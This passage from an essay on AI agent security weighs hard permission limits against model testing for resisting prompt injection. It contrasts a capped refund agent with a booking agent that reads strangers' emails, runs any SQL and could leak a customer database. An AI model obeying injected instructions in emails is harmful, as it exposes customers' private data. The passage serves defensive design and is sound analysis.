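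Other writers want firmer boundaries. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentator on the security blog mbgsec welcomes Meta's rule and criticises people at Anthropic and OpenAI who still claim that prompt injection can be fixed. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already advised against using language models in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Dehghantanha argues that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

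The engineering view is convincing for Fernhill's refunds. With fixed limits on the number and size of refunds, the owner can calculate her largest possible loss and decide whether she can afford it. She can use tests of the model to estimate how often she will lose money, but her business doesn't depend on the results.

This argument is much less convincing for the booking agent in the MATRA example, which could read emails from strangers, run any SQL and send messages. Nobody can cap the damage from a stolen customer database in the same way, and no refund or backup makes the data private again. Even a success rate of 0.4 per cent is too high if an attacker can send hundreds of emails. The developer should remove at least one of those permissions or replace unrestricted SQL with a few narrow tools, even if the agent then handles fewer requests.
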